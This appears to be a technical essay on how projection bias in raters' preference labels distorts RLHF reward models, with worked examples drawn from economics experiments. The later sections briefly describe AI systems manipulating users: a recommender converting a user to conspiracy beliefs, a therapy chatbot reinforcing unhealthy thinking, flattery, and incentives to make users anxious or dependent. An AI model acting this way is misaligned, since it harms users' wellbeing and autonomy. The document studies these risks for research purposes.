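# Correcting reward models for projection bias in human preference data

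## Projection bias and how reward models learn from choices

Projection bias is the tendency to expect future tastes to be closer to present tastes than they turn out to be. Hungry shoppers buy more food than they will want, and someone who plans a summer holiday in winter may choose somewhere too hot. Economists have studied the error for more than two decades, mostly in purchases and plans. It may matter for artificial intelligence too, because developers train chatbots partly on human judgements. Raters compare two responses and say which is better, and developers use many of these preference labels to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards responses with high scores. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

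Raters' preferences change with their circumstances. A rater comparing two explanations of a tax rule at the end of a long shift might pick the shorter one, while the person who later asks the chatbot about taxes may be fresh and want the detail. Whether the reward model learns what people want in general or only what they want when tired depends partly on how well a tired person can imagine being rested, which economists have modeled, and partly on how the fitting procedure treats the labels.

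### The definition

What an option is worth to a person often depends on the condition the person is in. Economists write this as u(c, s), a state-dependent utility, where c is the option and s is the state: hunger, mood or tiredness, but also slower things such as a habit. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, count as c any experience that bears on present well-being, noise and ill health included, so reading a chatbot's answer fits the scheme without strain. Their definition concerns a person who is in state s' now and has to predict the value of c in some other state s. They write ũ(c, s | s') for the prediction and assume that

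ũ(c, s | s') = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s').

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a person wrongly gives to present tastes when predicting future tastes. The prediction is correct when α = 0, and when α = 1 the person assumes that present tastes are permanent. For example, a long, careful answer might be worth 10 to someone who is rested and 4 to the same person when tired. If α is 0.5, the tired person predicts that the answer will be worth 7 tomorrow morning, after resting.

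The formula assumes that people see which way their tastes will move but underestimate how far. Loewenstein and colleagues draw on a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they could expect to be either hungry or full. Among workers who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry again, 78% picked an unhealthy snack; among those who were full and expected to be full again, 26% did. The figure was 42% for hungry workers who expected to be full, and 56% for full workers who expected to be hungry. If the first two groups show people's true preferences, the other two adjusted in the right direction but by too little.

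An error of this kind can change which option a person chooses. In the working paper that preceded the article, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) applied the formula to a choice between chips and fruit. The choice depends on the predicted advantage of chips over fruit, which is again a weighted average of the advantage in each state. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that chips are worth 2 less than fruit to a full person and 4 more to a hungry one. A hungry person who chooses for a time when she will be full should take the fruit. But she predicts an advantage for chips of −2(1 − α) + 4α, so she takes the chips if α exceeds one third.

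The model also assumes that people are unaware of the mistake while they are making it. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that someone might know the general tendency, as shoppers do who avoid the supermarket when hungry, but they set that variant aside. They assume people foresee their future state correctly, so a hungry worker knows she will be full after lunch and misjudges only how being full will change her tastes. One case they report fits the model poorly, because people seem to expect to get used to noise but in fact grow more irritated by it, so they get even the direction of the change wrong. Using a single α is also a simplification, since people may misjudge some states more than others.

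### Wrong forecasts and a right decision

Projection bias does not always lead to bad choices, as Kaufmann (2021) shows in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*. His example is Anna, a student with α = 0.5 who has an exam tomorrow. Each hour of study brings her a benefit of 3. The total cost of studying for e hours is e²/2, so the marginal cost, the unpleasantness of carrying on at that moment, is e. It is zero at the start, 2 after two hours and 3 after three.

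Anna's state is how tired she is. After studying for h hours, she predicts that the marginal cost at a later hour e will be halfway between the true value e and the value h she feels now, or 0.5e + 0.5h. She plans to stop when that prediction reaches 3, which happens at 6 − h hours. In the morning, with h = 0, she plans to study for six hours. After two hours she plans four in total, and after three hours she plans three, so she stops.

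Three hours is the best Anna could have done, because her net benefit, 3e − e²/2, peaks at e = 3 with a value of 4.5. Her earlier forecasts were all too optimistic, but they did no harm because she never had to act on a forecast alone. She repeatedly decides whether to continue right now. She makes that decision in the same state in which she does the studying, so s' = s and the two terms of the definition reduce to her true utility for any α. Before she reaches three hours, she underestimates how hard the remaining study will be, but continuing is worthwhile anyway. At three hours, the marginal cost of studying equals the marginal benefit and later minutes look worse, so she has no reason to continue. Kaufmann proves the result for any α below 1, provided that the marginal cost keeps rising and the marginal benefit does not.

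Biased forecasts do harm when people can't stop working whenever they want. If Anna had to commit herself in the morning, she would sign up for six hours, which bring 18 and cost 18, leaving no gain. Kaufmann suggests that this could happen with grading a pile of exams or a joint project with a friend. Rewards that come only on completion also cause problems. His second student, Alice, has the same α = 0.5 and faces a college application that takes six hours, costs 18 and is worth 12, so she should not start it. But under the formula she expects a cost of 9 at the outset, so she begins, and the remaining work never seems to her to cost more than the reward is worth. She finishes with a net loss of 6.

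A rater who says which response she likes better at this moment resembles Anna deciding whether to read another page, while a rater who says which response will be more useful next week, or to another person, resembles Anna in the morning with her six-hour plan.

### From labels to a trained model

In RLHF, developers normally start with a language model they have already trained to imitate good example answers, then collect comparisons of responses. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, the most common method is to show someone two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better and by how much. A five-point scale might run from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an early eight-point version left out the tie to force a choice. Before fitting the reward model, developers generally reduce the grades to a record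 of which response won. If both responses are wrong, the label marks the less bad one. Ordinary users also supply judgements through thumbs-up buttons or side-by-side answers in a live product.

Human preferences are only one source of training signal. A program can check a mathematical answer, and many teams now use labels from other AI models. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no correct answer, as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder. A reader's mood is likely to affect such judgments.

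To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to one prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(β[r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference in reward times β, the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably choices follow differences in reward. With a difference of 1 in favour of A, raters choose A 73% of the time if β is 1, 95% of the time if β is 3, and 55% of the time if β is 0.2. The plain Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1. Choices alone do not determine β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires calibrating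 against a reward that is already known.

β is the standard model's only allowance for human error, and it is an allowance for noise. A fixed β, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out, treats departures from the underlying reward as uniform random error with no systematic direction. However low β is, as long as it stays above zero the better response still wins more than half of its comparisons, and with enough labels the ranking comes out right. Projection bias does not behave like that. The hungry person in the snack example chose chips for a reason, and would go on choosing them however often one asked.

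Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The training procedure computes −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) for each label, with β set to 1, and minimises the total. Labels to which the model assigns low probability have more effect than those it already predicts with confidence. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and the model can fit that pair exactly, the difference in reward settles at log(73/27), or about 1. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change it. In practice the reward model is a large neural network that is rarely trained on many votes for one pair and has to generalise from features that many pairs share. A preference for short answers in one batch of labels can therefore affect the scores of responses that no rater has read.

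In the last step developers train the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy, to produce responses with a high reward. Left to itself this would drive the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. (Some texts write β for this penalty, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, among them; it has nothing to do with the β of the Bradley–Terry model.) The ideal solution, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out for the case of a reward model distorted by raters' states, has a simple form:

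new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/λ).

If two responses were equally likely at the start and differ in reward by 1, the optimal policy with λ = 1 produces the higher-scored one 73% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With λ = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and with λ = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the example shows how a weak penalty can turn a modest majority among raters into near-certainty in the trained model.

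### One reward behind every label

The reward in these steps depends only on the prompt and the response, not on any state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this the stable target assumption, under which each pair of responses has one fixed probability that people would prefer the first, and disagreement among labels is noise around that probability. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes the similar point that using a single reward model, as most RLHF systems do, assumes preferences are stable and uniform enough for one global objective.

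Hardly anyone defends the assumption as a description of people. Lambert lists the conditions under which utility theory permits a single score and judges that RLHF meets essentially none of them, partly because preferences drift during and after labelling. Some direct evidence of instability comes from *Moral Change or Noise?*, in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Every session included the same six comparisons, twice each. On average, people departed from their own usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often in hard cases. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed merely erratic, perhaps because of flagging attention or the time of day. β is meant to account for erratic answers, not for changes that follow from the rater's condition and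 go in the same direction whenever that condition recurs. A record of choices does not show by itself which of the two has occurred.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that if tastes depend on the rater's state, the reward model fits the probability of each preference averaged over the states the raters were in. Their paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements. If those states vary independently and centre on the stable target, their effects average out as more labels are collected. If most raters were tired, the average leans towards tired judgement, and more labels collected under the same conditions only make the estimate of that average more precise. Agreement among raters would not reveal the problem, since a uniformly exhausted workforce could produce very consistent labels. Researchers can usually obtain the prompt, the responses, the choice and often a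 time, but seldom anything about the rater's condition. Telling raters to answer as they would when rested might help somewhat, but under the 2003 definition, a tired rater who sincerely follows that instruction still gives tired tastes a weight of α.

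## Which labels can contain the bias, and whose tastes should count

Projection bias is an error of forecasting, so it has no effect when people choose something for themselves to use in their current state, as Anna did each time she decided whether to go on studying. This suggests testing any preference label by asking what the person had to predict to give it. A label that required no guess about taste in another state, or about another person's taste, does not contain projection bias, though it may still be careless or useless for training.

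### Five kinds of data

The table applies the test to five kinds of data that a developer might learn preferences from. The classification is an inference from the definition, not a published scheme.

| Data | Example | Forecast of taste | Can projection bias enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice for one's own immediate use | Picking which of two answers to read now | None | No |
| Choice for one's own later use | Setting how long next month's daily briefings should be | Own taste in a later state | Yes, if the state will differ |
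| Judgement on behalf of unknown users | A paid rater marking the more helpful answer | Other people's tastes, in states the rater cannot see | Yes |
| Rating after the event | Scoring yesterday's answer out of five | None, unless the question asks about future use or other people | Usually not, but attribution bias can |
| Behaviour logs | Clicks, saved articles, subscriptions | Depends on the action | For subscriptions and saved articles, yes; for most clicks, no |

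Raters are usually asked to pick the better of two responses without being told whom it should be better for. One rater may choose the answer she would rather read at that moment, while another guesses what a typical user would want, and both record their choices in the same form. A rater who tries to predict users' tastes but fully projects her own onto them (α = 1) produces the same labels she would if she ignored users and reported her own present taste, so a developer cannot tell from the labels alone which she did.

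A label can pass the test and still make the reward model wrong. Suppose a tired rater accurately reports that she would rather have the short answer now, and a developer uses her label to train a chatbot for rested readers. The reward model will be wrong for those readers, although the rater made no mistake. The developer needs to know what state she was in when she gave the label. Teaching her to forecast better would not help, because she was not forecasting.

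Behaviour logs mix several kinds of decision. A user who asks a chatbot for a shorter answer is saying what they want now, but one who takes out a yearly subscription in a frantic week is also guessing what they will want in calmer weeks. Anyone fitting a model to logs would have to separate these kinds of decision before applying a correction.

Labels can also contain forecasts that have nothing to do with taste. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. Which route deserves the better label depends on how well the car will drive after training. In their study, changing what human raters believed the agent could do changed the raters' preferences. A wrong belief about the agent's abilities can make a label wrong, but it is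 not projection bias, because it does not involve the rater's own tastes.

### Judging for other people

Paid raters are seldom the people who will read the chatbot's answers, so the form of the error that concerns them most is interpersonal projection. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, extend the 2003 model to cover it. In the notation used here, if rater i is in state s_i and user j will be in state s_j, the rater predicts that option c is worth

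(1 − α) u_j(c, s_j) + α u_i(c, s_i)

to the user. In this version α draws in the rater's lasting personal tastes as well as her passing state.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with coffee mugs. People ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect, so ownership is a state that changes how much they value the thing. In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) gave mugs to 19 of 43 economics students, chosen at random, and asked them for the lowest price they would accept. They asked the other 24 for the highest price they would pay. Sellers asked $6.37 on average and buyers offered $1.85. Sellers guessed that buyers would offer an average of $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would ask an average of $4.39.

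If each guess is a weighted average of the two true prices, the weight that each side put on its own position is easy to work out:

- sellers: (3.93 − 1.85) / (6.37 − 1.85) ≈ 0.46
- buyers: (6.37 − 4.39) / (6.37 − 1.85) ≈ 0.44

These weights are calculated from group averages and have no margin of error. The same calculation for an earlier experiment in the series, with 61 students, gives about 0.36 and 0.35. There was little sign in the second experiment that people anchored on their own price after writing it down or didn't try hard. Half the participants guessed before stating their own price, and half could earn $2 for a guess within 50 cents, but neither change made a significant difference. Some of the students in the first experiment had learned about the endowment effect in a lecture that described a very similar mug study. They did no better than the rest, though Van Boven and colleagues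 did not test what these students remembered.

Part of the sellers' 0.46 may have nothing to do with owning a mug, because people tend to overestimate what others will pay for things in general. According to *Why do we overestimate others' willingness to pay?*, this tendency has no single cause. It does not explain the buyers' error, because they guessed too low.

In a further experiment, Van Boven and colleagues had 26 students act as agents, each with $10 to buy a mug for a hypothetical buyer and permission to keep the change. The agents offered $4.92 on average, but owners wanted $6.83 and accepted only 19% of the offers. The agents earned an average of 75 cents; if they had all offered $6.50, they would have averaged $2.15. In the last experiment of the series, agents who had been given a mug of their own offered $6.24, against $5.36 for agents without one. Owning a mug seems to have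 helped them imagine the owner's state.

Bodily states have a similar effect. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reviews a 2003 experiment in which Van Boven and Loewenstein stopped people at a campus gym, just before or just after at least twenty minutes of hard exercise, and had them read about three hikers lost without food or water. Of the people who had not yet exercised, 57% thought thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88% of those who had. When asked how they themselves would feel in the hikers' place, 61% of the first group and 92% of the second chose thirst. Exercise had no separate effect on predictions about the hikers once the analysis accounted for these self-predictions.

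The review concludes that people judge others in two stages: they imagine themselves in the other person's situation, then adjust for ways in which that person differs from them. In a companion study, 79% of participants said, without being prompted, that they had imagined themselves in the hikers' place. A later experiment by O'Brien and Ellsworth, which the review also describes, found that being out in the cold made people expect a lost hiker to suffer from cold, but not when the hiker held opposing political views. Raters who see users as very unlike themselves might therefore project less, though the study gives no evidence that they would guess more accurately. The hiker studies cannot measure accuracy because the hikers were fictional.

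Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch could check the guesses, and their task is closer to labelling. They recruited people online to count symbols in grids, which took about 75 seconds each, and asked how many more grids they would do for a bonus. Workers who had done five grids were willing to do 10.6 more per dollar, compared with 6.8 for workers who had done twenty. A separate group did the same counting and guessed the workers' answers, earning 50 cents for each close guess.

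| Predictor | Guessing about | Average guess, grids per dollar | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh workers | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Tired | Tired workers | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Fresh | Tired workers | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Tired | Fresh workers (first guess) | 8.4 | 10.6 |

Predictors in the same state as the workers were accurate on average. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers by about 50%, and tired predictors underestimated fresh workers by about 21%. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch regard the 21% error as the cleaner measure, because the fresh predictors had not yet done twenty grids, and part of their error came from not knowing how tedious the grids would become.

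Someone who knows nothing about other people except that they are people has one data point, themselves, and it is sensible to use it. Robyn Dawes made this argument about earlier studies of social projection, and it may explain some of the mug results too. It works less well here. One group of predictors guessed accurately about fresh workers while fresh themselves. After fifteen more grids, they guessed about the same fresh workers again and lowered their guesses by about 19%, although they had learned nothing new about fresh workers and were just tired. The revision made their guesses less accurate and reduced their expected earnings.

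Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimate that predictors put a weight of 0.23 on their own willingness to work when guessing about others, or 0.41 if the burden of effort rises more steeply. The kind of calculation used for the mugs gives about 0.57 for the tired predictors' first guesses, but that comparison is less reliable because the two groups of workers were offered different bonuses. The direction of the error is much better established than its size. As a rough comparison, fresh workers overestimated their own later willingness by about 30%, while fresh predictors overestimated other people's by 50%. An α taken from people's choices for themselves may therefore be too low for raters who judge on behalf of strangers.

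Weights of this size can reverse a label, much as they reversed the choice between chips and fruit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rested user would value the long answer 2 more than the short one, while a tired rater values it 3 less than the short one. The rater marks the long answer as better only if α is below 0.4. She would therefore label the pair correctly with the weight of 0.35 from the first mug experiment, but incorrectly with the 0.44 from the second.

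### Ratings after the event

Someone who rates an answer after using it has no future taste to predict, so projection bias usually does not arise, but attribution bias can. *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice* (Haggag, Pope and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a diner who tries a new restaurant when very hungry and later rates it highly although the food was mediocre. The diner credits the restaurant with enjoyment that came from being hungry. The paper reports finding this bias in an experiment that varied how thirsty people were when they first tried a drink. It also reports the bias in data on thousands of amusement-park visitors, whose plans to return, and actual returns, depended on the weather during their last visit.

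A Chinese university's catalogue marks this article as retracted but gives no reason. The article also appears elsewhere under a second identifier, so the mark may apply to a duplicate record. The idea does not depend on this article. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, who ran their own experiment on attribution bias, trace the idea to psychological work from the 1970s in which excitement or fear affected people's opinion of someone they had just met.

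Projection bias makes a label depend on the rater's state while judging, whereas attribution bias makes it depend on their state when they used the product. Suppose a user panics over a tax form the night before the deadline, gets help from a chatbot, and rates it the next morning when calm. If relief at getting the form done inflates the rating, that is attribution bias, and correcting for the user's calm state that morning would not remove it. The two errors can also occur together. Answering a survey question such as "Would you use this again?" requires a forecast, which the user may base on a memory that already credits the chatbot with the effects of the panic.

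### Present bias, changing tastes and careless answers

Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, can produce much the same behaviour as projection bias. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a stressed student who starts smoking, planning to stop after graduation, because she underestimates how strong the craving will be by then. A student with present bias might know exactly how hard stopping will be and smoke anyway because she gives extra weight to the immediate relief. The snack experiment separates the two biases fairly well because both snacks would arrive a week later, so impatience gave nobody a reason to let present hunger influence the choice. A rater who skims to finish sooner may be impatient, but is not mispredicting anyone's future tastes.

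A person's tastes can also change. She might find coffee unpleasant in January, enjoy it by June, and report both correctly. She makes an error only if she predicted in January that she would like it less in June than she actually does. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that their 2003 model covers only how well people predict changes in their tastes, not how those tastes change. Two conflicting labels from the same rater in different weeks are therefore not evidence of the bias unless at least one was meant as a prediction.

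Purely random mistakes, the kind that β allows for, shrink a majority but don't reverse it. If 73% of rested raters prefer answer A, and tired raters have the same preference but answer at random half the time, about 61% of the tired raters still choose A. Real careless mistakes may favor one answer over another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the raters who answered most inconsistently from two sets of ratings. The majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistent answers were skewed.

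Screening for inconsistency would do little about projection bias, since a rater who is tired every Friday can still answer consistently every time a question is repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues note a similar weakness when raters consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative". These raters' answers are stable and sincere but don't measure what the developer wanted.

### Whose taste is the target

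A forecast can be wrong only relative to a target it should have matched. For the snack experiment, Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger* states that when a choice has delayed consequences, the preferences that matter are the ones people will have when those consequences arrive. For a chatbot, the target would then be the user's taste at the moment of use. A developer might instead aim for the user's average taste across different states, or for the user's considered taste, meaning what the user would want after reflection and knowing the facts.

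The choice affects which answer wins. Suppose, as before, that a long answer is worth 10 to a rested reader and 4 to a tired one, a short answer is worth 6 to either, and readers are rested 40% of the time. If the reader's state is known, a chatbot can give long answers to rested readers and short ones to tired readers, for an average value of 7.6. Otherwise it has to pick one style, and the long answer has the higher average, 6.4 to 6. But these averages compare a tired person's units of value with a rested person's, and choices reveal little about how to do that. If both of the tired reader's values are doubled, she still prefers the short answer, but the short answer now has the higher average, 9.6 to 8.8. Serving each reader's taste at the moment of use avoids this comparison, provided the reader's state is known.

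Considered taste is harder to identify, as ratings of life on dialysis illustrate. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance in which people who were not patients predicted that life on long-term dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Patients on dialysis rated it 0.56. In the model, the state is how accustomed a person is to dialysis, and outsiders seem to underestimate how far people adapt. We can't calculate α from these two figures alone, because we would also need to know the quality of life on dialysis for someone not yet used to it.

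Loewenstein and colleagues report that making the scale more precise widened the gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings, which is evidence against the idea that the two groups simply use the scale differently. Exercises meant to make outsiders consider more than the illness lowered their estimates further, so a narrow focus on the illness may not explain the gap either. Getting people to think about adaptation, however, could bring their predictions closer to what patients report. A study that followed patients waiting for a kidney also found prediction errors. Those who received a transplant overestimated the quality of life they would report a year later, and those who did not underestimated it.

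Patients know better than healthy people what patients will report about life on dialysis. But a healthy person who accepts that she would one day rate her life on dialysis at 0.56 might still give up a great deal to avoid it, because she cares about things that dialysis would take away. She has made no forecasting error, so adjusting for α would not bring her view into line with the patients' view. Someone would have to decide whether her present values or her later ones should count.

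Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They replace the single reward function with a family, R_θ, where θ is everything in a person's mind that affects an evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way for the AI to behave is best according to every θ the person could reach. Their example is Bob, who does not want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories but would want them constantly if he came to believe in them.

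Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, three of which come close to the targets above. The first scores each moment by the person's θ at that moment. This corresponds to taste at the time of use, and is roughly what recommenders do when they maximise clicks. In Bob's case the first conspiracy video scores −100 and each later one +100, so over more than two steps the best policy is to convert him. The second weights each θ by how likely it would have been without the AI. This resembles an average over time, but it can still reward unwanted influence. The third, privileged reward, resembles considered taste and requires someone to decide which θ is correct. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to another objective, in which people judge the whole interaction afterwards, and suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

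How to handle projection bias depends on what caused the user's state. A chatbot does not cause the long shift that leaves its user tired, so rewarding it for fitting its answer to her tiredness gives it little incentive to make her more tired. But if a chatbot can make users anxious or dependent, and is scored by their tastes in that state, it has an incentive to put them in it.

Some would object to making any correction, arguing that none of a person's states has authority over the others. On this view, if she likes long answers in the morning and short ones when she is tired, both preferences are equally hers, and calling either a distortion means taking sides. Carroll and colleagues partly support this objection. They show that retelling Bob's story with the same numbers can make the influence on him seem welcome, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right target, and they doubt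 that any definitive standard exists.

The objection that correcting for projection bias favours one state's tastes over another's is weaker than it first appears. The correction aims to recover what the users named in the question want, whatever state they are in. If a tired rater is asked what rested users want and wrongly predicts that they want short answers, the correction favours longer ones. A rested rater who guesses about tired users makes the opposite mistake, and correcting it would favour shorter answers.

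This reply doesn't help when the dispute is over which state to serve. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. She may have forecast her craving perfectly, which could be why she made the first request. Her taste at the moment of use favours the burger and her considered taste probably does not, and a better estimate of α would not settle which should count. One cautious rule in their comparison lets the AI take only actions that score higher than inaction under every reachable θ. This avoids taking sides, but in a case like Bob's it permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues hope that an assistant might learn to help acceptably without a theory of which self comes first, as people do with one another.

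When a user is tired, hungry or in a hurry, her tastes at that moment seem like the sensible default. She is the one the answer affects, and following her current tastes rarely constrains her later. The case for this default is much weaker if she has left a standing instruction like Alice's, or if the chatbot helped to cause her state. Developers have to specify which tastes to use in the instructions to raters, because raters asked only "which is better?" must each decide for themselves.

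## How the bias passes from labels into the reward and the trained model

Developers usually fit a single reward model to labels from many raters, who gave them in whatever states they happened to be in. Two formulas from earlier are enough to work out what projection bias does to the result: the 2003 definition of a biased prediction, and the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose. Write Δu(s) for the value of response A minus the value of response B to a person in state s. If a rater in state s' judges on behalf of a user in state s, the log-odds that she marks A as better are

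β[(1 − α)Δu(s) + αΔu(s')].

The individual formulas are published, but their combination and everything derived from it here are inferences. The combination assumes that people in the same state have the same tastes and that the rater knows which state the user is in.

When α is 1, the labels record only raters' present tastes. The reward model then resembles one that Carroll and colleagues describe, which keeps optimising for the tastes a person had when the reward was learned. In their example, a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he might later have questioned.

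### Tilt and shrinkage

Prompts sometimes give away the user's state ("I'm boarding in five minutes"), so suppose the reward model can recognise it but knows nothing about the raters. For users in state s, the difference in reward that it learns is roughly the average of the log-odds above over all the raters who judged for such users. Let D_raters be the average of Δu across the raters' states and D_users the average across the users' states. The correct difference would be βΔu(s), and a little algebra splits the error into two terms:

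αβ(D_raters − D_users) + αβ(D_users − Δu(s)).

The term on the left is the same for every user, and it shifts the reward towards whatever the raters' usual states favour. Choosing raters whose mix of states matches the users' makes this term zero.

The other term, a shrinkage, pulls the reward for each state towards the overall average, so differences between states are 1 − α times their true size. It averages to zero across users. It doesn't depend on the raters' mix of states, so matching the mix doesn't remove it. A developer who knew α could reverse the shrinkage with an inverse formula.

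An ordinary reward model without information about the user's state must give a response the same score for tired and rested users. It loses all the variation between them whatever α is, so the tilt is the only remaining concern.

### Tired raters and brief answers

Suppose brief answers are worth 1 more than full ones to tired users and 1 less to rested users, and the two kinds of user are equally common, so the true average difference is zero. Tired raters supply 80% of the labels, β is 1, and α is 0.4. The value of α is within the range of the rough weights from the mug and counting experiments, and the other numbers are invented.

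| User | Rater | Share of labels | Log-odds for brief | Raters choosing brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | Tired | 40% | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 73.1% |
| Tired | Rested | 10% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 55.0% |
| Rested | Tired | 40% | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | 45.0% |
| Rested | Rested | 10% | −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0 | 26.9% |

Brief answers win 55.4% of all the comparisons, so a reward model that is not given data on anyone's state learns a gap of log(55.4/44.6), or 0.22, in favour of brevity. The comparisons would have split evenly if the raters had been unbiased, however many of them were tired, or even with biased raters if half the labels had come from rested people.

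The gap could easily be larger. The raters described in Section 2 who ignore users and report their own taste act as if α were 1. If half the raters in each state did this, brief answers would win 59.7% of the time and the gap would be 0.39.

A reward model that could recognise the user's state would learn +0.82 for tired users and −0.35 for rested ones, instead of +1 and −1. With equal numbers of tired and rested raters, it would learn +0.58 and −0.58, which removes the tilt towards tired users' preferences but leaves both values too close to zero.

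In this case the shrinkage does little damage, because both signs are still right. It matters more when the average is far from zero. Suppose brief answers are worth 3 more than full ones to tired users and 1 less to rested users. The average is then +1, and even with perfectly balanced raters the model learns only −0.17 for rested users, instead of −1. If α were above one half, the sign would change, and the model would favour brief answers for rested users, who prefer full ones.

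### What pooled labels measure

These learned values differ slightly from the formula's (0.58 instead of 0.60, for instance) because a reward model fits the share of raters who chose each response, not the average of their log-odds. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze such pooling in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model does not receive; one of their examples is the day of the week. They prove that a model fitted to such labels ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins.

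Borda count gives little weight to how much a response matters to the people who want it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about a federal grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out. The students who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone when some context is hidden.

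This complicates the case in which brief answers are worth +3 to tired users and −1 to rested ones. Without projection bias, the pooled gap would be 0.45, well below the true average of 1. With α = 0.4 and balanced raters, it would be 0.70, which is closer because projection makes the rested users' objections look milder. So a pooled reward that misses the average is not in itself evidence of projection bias, and removing the bias would sometimes move the pooled reward further from the average.

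An experiment by the same researchers shows a hidden condition affecting a real reward model. They used a public dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, and a model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%. A model trained on both, without any indication of which labels were which, did so for 25.1%. The hidden condition here was the raters' instructions, but a reward model would have no way to treat the raters' mood differently.

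Tired raters are probably also less consistent, which would weaken the case for balancing the number of labels from tired and rested raters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies a model in which β varies between comparisons, depending on how hard the difference is to notice. β could vary with the rater's state in the same way. If it is 0.5 for tired raters and 1 for rested ones, equal numbers of labels no longer cancel in the original example. Rested raters choose more consistently, so the reward tilts by 0.08 towards full answers. With 80% tired raters, the reward tilts by 0.08 towards brief answers, so switching to equal numbers would reverse the tilt without reducing it.

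### How training enlarges the gap

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk study raters worn down by distressing work and trace a similar error through to the trained model. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing a response by δ, the pooled probability changes by f × δ. With their illustrative values of f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a pair of responses that would have split raters evenly splits them 53 to 47, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. Their argument applies to any change in what raters choose, whether or not projection bias causes it.

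Training then multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows the result for Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's gap and for the tired raters' gap, assuming the starting model was equally likely to give either response.

| λ | Favoured response, gap of 0.12 | Favoured response, gap of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
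| 1 | 53% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 95% | 99.6% |

At λ = 0.1, the model answers briefly nine times out of ten, even though its users are evenly divided. The training worked correctly and found the best policy for the reward it was given.

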